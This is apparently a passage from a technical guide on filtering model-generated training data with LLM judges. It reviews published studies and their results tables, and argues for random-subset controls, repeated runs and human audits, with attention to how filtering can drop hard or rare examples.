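*OpenCodeReasoning* (2025), a dataset of programming solutions written by large models, shows how misleading the result can be. Some of its problems came with tests that a program could run, so the researchers could separate working solutions from faulty ones without a judge. They then trained a 14B Qwen model on three versions of the data:

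| Training data | Solutions | LiveCodeBench score | CodeContests score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 445,618 | 54.1 | 16.59 |
| Correct solutions only | 151,251 | 47.0 | 15.34 |
| Incorrect solutions only | 151,251 | 52.3 | 15.53 |

The incorrect solutions came from harder problems, so they trained a better model than the same number of correct ones. A judge that got every verdict wrong would therefore look better than a perfect judge if the two were compared by the models trained on the data they kept.

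### Which comparisons a claim needs

Comparing models trained on filtered and unfiltered data shows whether filtering was worthwhile, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the judge's choices. The filtered set is also smaller, which can change the result even if the judge chose at random.

Comparing the filtered set with a random subset of equal size removes the difference in size. If the filtered set trains a better model than the random one, the judge's choices caused the improvement. He and colleagues similarly held the size fixed, training web agents on 100,000 steps at each cutoff.

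Training also involves chance, so two runs on the same data can give different scores. A team needs several runs of each version, with a new random subset each time, to see whether the gain is larger than the variation between runs.

A judge that passes all these comparisons may still be inaccurate, because it could beat random selection by keeping longer answers or a useful mix of topics. A team therefore needs human audits to measure the judge's accuracy.

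### A pipeline built from 24 labelled examples

*LLMSR@XLLM25* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes Less is More, a pipeline that came third in a competition on extracting structured reasoning. Entrants had only 24 labelled examples. Given a logic question and a written solution, their systems had to list the conditions in the question, split the solution into statements, find the evidence for each statement and decide whether the evidence supported it.

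The pipeline generates and filters its own training data:

1. GPT-4o writes instructions for the task, using the labelled examples as a guide.
2. For each question in LogiQA, a set of 7,376 logic questions, a program finds the most similar labelled examples and adds them to the prompt. GPT-4o then writes a reasoning trace with statements, evidence and verdicts.
3. Rule checks remove malformed JSON, traces with fewer than two steps and other parsing failures. This leaves 1,940 traces.
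4. A small reward model scores each trace twice, once with five similar examples in the prompt and once with none. The filter keeps traces with a reward above zero, using one of the two scores or their average.
5. The researchers train separate Llama 3 8B models on the remaining data for the different parts of the task.

These are the results on the competition's public test set, with F1 on a scale from 0 to 100:

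| Filter | Traces | Question F1 | Statement F1 | Evidence F1 | Reasoning F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 1,940 | 56.87 | 36.72 | 10.80 | 5.20 |
| Reward without examples | 1,309 | 62.76 | 38.05 | 12.79 | 7.15 |
| Reward with five examples | 1,377 | 65.89 | 38.26 | 14.45 | 7.70 |
| Average of both rewards | 1,346 | 66.71 | 39.21 | 14.92 | 8.98 |

All three reward filters beat the rules alone on every measure, with about 30% less data. Yuan and colleagues conclude that data quality matters more than quantity. But they didn't train on a random subset of about 1,350 traces, and they report no repeated runs, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from using the reward model to select traces.

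The largest gain was in question parsing, which the researchers say the reward didn't assess. GPT-4o may parse well the same questions it reasons well about, so selecting good traces would also select good parses. The filter may also have favoured certain kinds of question, or the gain may be partly due to chance. The three reward filters drew sets of similar size from the same 1,940 traces, yet their question F1 scores differ by up to four points.

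The reward model gave one score to a whole trace, but a trace in the averaged set contains about seven steps, each with its own verdict. A trace could therefore pass with several incorrect verdicts. One published example concerns a meeting of eight people and how many of the others each person knew. The record gives a verdict of true to the statement that some members may know only what they have seen on television or at a briefing, although the question's figures have nothing to do with television. The paper doesn't report whether this trace passed the reward filter.

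Nobody compared the rewards with human verdicts, so the filter's accept rates are unknown. The cutoff of zero also has no fixed meaning for a reward model trained on preferences. The rules discarded 5,436 traces, compared with about 600 for the reward model. The paper has no result for training without the rules, so the effect of discarding those traces is unknown too.

### Results with a random subset

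An older study, *Automated Data Curation for Robust Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chen and Mueller, 2024), has the control that *Less is More* lacks. Chen and Mueller deliberately corrupted a fifth of the answers in three training sets. In SQuAD-N and DROP-N, which contain questions about a passage, they replaced some answers with a random sentence from the passage. In Emails-N, they swapped answers between emails.

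They then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on all the data or on half of it, selected by one of two filters. One filter used GPT-3.5 to score each answer from 1 to 5. The other, their own method, estimated confidence in each answer by combining the model's rating of it with how well it matched other answers the model generated. The table shows accuracy on a clean test set.

| Training data | SQuAD-N | Emails-N | DROP-N |
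|---|---|---|---|
| All records | 64.5% | 43.0% | 56.8% |
| Random half | 62.9% | 43.0% | 65.2% |
| Half with the highest scores | 78.4% | 39.7% | 73.0% |
| Half with the highest confidence | 81.5% | 46.7% | 71.7% |

On SQuAD-N, both filters beat the random half by more than 15 points, which is good evidence that the selection helped. On DROP-N, the score filter seems to improve on the full data by 16 points, but a random half also improves on it by 8. On Emails-N, the score filter did worse than random selection. The paper reports no repeated runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

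Each filter discarded half of the records, although only a fifth were corrupted. Even if it caught every corrupted record, it discarded at least 30 of every 80 intact ones. A filter can therefore improve training despite a false-reject rate that would be unacceptable if the records themselves were the product.

Later experiments on reasoning data found less benefit. *OpenThoughts* (2025) generated 63,200 answers, applied different filters and sampled 31,600 answers from what each filter kept. For mathematics, random selection beat every other filter. Some filters did better for code and science, but none gave enough of an advantage over training on all the answers, so the researchers stopped filtering answers.

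*Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the average of three random selections with automatic methods, none of which was an LLM judge. When each method selected 10,000 examples from 5.8 million, random selection balanced across sources scored 41.1 on average. A method based on how much the question helps a model predict the answer scored 35.8. The best method chose examples that resembled the target task and scored 50.5, which suggests that relevance can matter more than general quality.

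*NaturalReasoning* (2025) reports a result that supports filtering with a judge. Llama 3.3 70B checked generated answers to science questions against reference answers, and a model trained on the smaller set that passed did better than one trained on the unfiltered set. An extraction judge would not have reference answers to check against.

### A small judge at large scale

*FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026) turned web documents into more than a billion pairs of instructions and answers. This is close to extraction, because at least 80% of each answer in its training examples had to come directly from the document. A distilled judge with 3.8 billion parameters rated the pairs from 1 to 5, and the filter kept those that scored at least 4.

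The researchers trained 1.8B models from scratch on data filtered by the judge and on unfiltered data. They trained each model on the same number of tokens, so the unfiltered data serves as a control. The last column shows how often each version won when GPT-4 Turbo compared the two models' answers.

| Source text | Filter | MixEval | MixEval-Hard | MT-Bench-101 (out of 10) | Wins on AlpacaEval |
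|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 billion tokens | No judge | 30.1% | 20.2% | 2.6 | 53.5% |
| 23 billion tokens | Judge | 31.7% | 19.2% | 2.8 | 46.5% |
| 300 billion tokens | No judge | 33.3% | 21.8% | 3.6 | 38.6% |
| 300 billion tokens | Judge | 33.0% | 21.8% | 3.9 | 61.4% |

Patel and colleagues conclude that judging improves performance overall, especially on AlpacaEval. The AlpacaEval results support this for the larger corpus, but with the smaller one, the model trained on judged data lost slightly more often than it won. Accuracy on MixEval, which has reference answers, hardly changed with either corpus. The clearer gains came on open-ended tests that LLMs graded without reference answers, so those gains may partly reflect preferences the graders share with the filter's judge.

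### How inaccurate a useful filter can be

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out when training on filtered data succeeds in a simple case. Model collapse is the decline in performance that can follow when models train on generated data. In their theory, each item has one of two labels, and the generator gets a share p of them wrong. With v as the judge's accept rate for valid items and w as its accept rate for wrong ones, the breakdown point is:

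p* = 1 / (1 + w/v)

With unlimited data, the trained model becomes perfectly accurate if p is below p* and learns the opposite of the correct labels if p is above p*.

The filter keeps more valid items than wrong ones when (1 − p) × v > p × w, or equivalently, when p < v / (v + w). It therefore succeeds if its precision is above 50%.

| Filter | Valid items accepted | Wrong items accepted | Share of wrong labels it can tolerate |
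|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| The invented judge from earlier sections | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| A stricter judge | 60% | 5% | 92% |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The stricter judge does well here because false rejects are harmless when data is unlimited. When the supply of text is limited, false rejects reduce the number of examples. The theory also implies that unfiltered data is good enough whenever fewer than half of the labels are wrong, so it can't by itself explain gains from filtering data that was already mostly right.

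The condition assumes a simple linear classifier, the same accept rates for both labels and independent decisions about each item. Extraction breaks these assumptions, but the condition is still a useful check for each relation. Suppose 60% of the generated triples for an inferred relation are wrong, and the judge accepts 60% of the valid ones and 50% of the wrong ones. The 60% error rate is above the breakdown point of about 55%, so most of the kept triples for that relation are wrong, even if precision across the whole dataset is high.

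Feng and colleagues also tested the idea on a model that computes the eigenvalues of a matrix. The generator was within 1% of the right answer for about 20% of matrices. A new model trained on ten million unfiltered outputs did worse than the generator, while a perfect filter nearly doubled the accuracy. With filters that kept every right answer and some wrong ones, the new model overtook the generator at a breakdown point of about 0.65, equivalent to accepting about 54% of wrong answers. About two-thirds of the kept answers were still wrong by the 1% standard, though some were presumably close. The researchers describe 0.65 as near the generator's error rate, which was about 80%. The theory allows only one wrong label, but an eigenvalue can be wrong in many ways, so an exact match would be surprising.

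In a second experiment, Llama 2 wrote news summaries, and the filter kept those scored as most predictable by a model. Selection by a Llama 3 model, which wrote better summaries itself, did about as well as random selection, while selection by Llama 2 did better. The comparison with random selection showed that a stronger model is not automatically a better filter.

### What repeated filtering does

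Some teams use filtered records to retrain their generator, then filter its new output and train again. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analysed this loop for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. Filtering removes some of the random variation in the generated data but adds the judge's bias:

expected squared error = remaining random variation + (bias)²

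One round of filtering and retraining helps if it reduces variance by more than the squared bias it adds. Over many rounds, with enough data, the model converges on what the judge rates as correct, whether or not it is. A stricter judge speeds this up but doesn't change the result.

A similar pattern appeared in a small image model that began with 500 real handwritten digits. A judge trained on 60,000 real images improved the generated digits over 40 rounds, although most of the gain came early. With weaker judges, quality levelled off sooner or fell. In extraction, a judge that wrongly links Zhang Yi to Wei could pass that mistake to the generator, and each round would make it harder to remove.

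### How rare and hard cases disappear

A filter can raise the average quality of a training set while removing examples that would improve the model most. In an invented example, the judge accepts 90% of valid triples that a sentence states outright but only 50% of those a reader has to infer. It accepts 20% of wrong triples of either kind.

| | Stated outright | Inferred | All |
|---|---|---|---|
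| Generated | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Valid before filtering | 720 (90%) | 120 (60%) | 840 (84%) |
| Kept | 664 | 76 | 740 |
| Valid after filtering | 648 (98%) | 60 (79%) | 708 (96%) |

Precision rises for both stated and inferred triples, but the model trains on half as many valid inferred ones. It may then miss more inferred triples yet score higher overall, because most test triples are stated outright.

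In competition mathematics, a model's average accuracy can hide weak results on the hardest questions. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) collected published results for models trained on different amounts of data. Training on 1,000 selected examples gave an average accuracy of 56.7%, compared with 53.3% for training on all 59,000 examples they were selected from. On the hardest questions, accuracy was 28.4% with 1,000 examples and 64.9% with a million. The 1,000 and the million came from different datasets, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

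One theoretical analysis suggests that keeping only hard examples works best when data is plentiful and the generator is already good at the task. In simulations with little data or a poor generator, training on everything worked better. Most extraction projects with rare relations have little data on them and generators that handle them badly.

Even a perfect judge wouldn't prevent the loss of hard examples. In *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*, Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024) had models write solutions to mathematics problems, kept only those with the correct final answer and trained the models on them, repeating this for several rounds. The kept solutions were shorter than the original training solutions, and fewer of them were for hard problems. The filter had an answer key, but the models seldom solved the hard problems, so there were few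 correct solutions to keep. The models stopped improving after the third round. When the researchers added a correct solution for every problem a model had failed to solve, all the models they tested performed better.

Deliberately keeping harder items can also lower performance. In *SPARQ* (2025), a study of generated mathematics problems, the problems that a model found harder were also more likely to be invalid. Keeping only harder problems raised performance by 0.075% with a small dataset and lowered it with a larger one. *OpenMMReasoner* (2025), a project on reasoning about images and text, tested filtering by difficulty and by length. Both filters lowered performance, which the paper attributes to less variety among the answers, so the project kept all 583,000 examples.

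Filtering each group separately can preserve variety. Yi and colleagues kept the best 10% of images for each digit, because a single cutoff would have filled the training set with the digits that were easiest to generate. An extraction team could set a separate cutoff for each relation, but it would need human labels to check that most records kept for rare relations are valid.

Another way is to correct doubtful records instead of deleting them. Chen and Mueller had their newly trained model write replacement answers and used those that GPT-3.5 rated better than the originals with high confidence. After another round of training, accuracy on the emails rose from 46.7% to 56.3%. For rare relations, human corrections would be safer, because a model trained on few examples of a relation is likely to write poor replacements.

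None of these studies measured the loss of rare relations from extracted records. A team could do so by training one model on filtered data and another on a random subset of equal size, then comparing their recall for each relation. The test passages need human labels and must not have gone through the filter, since a judge that removes hard passages from the training data would remove them from the test too.
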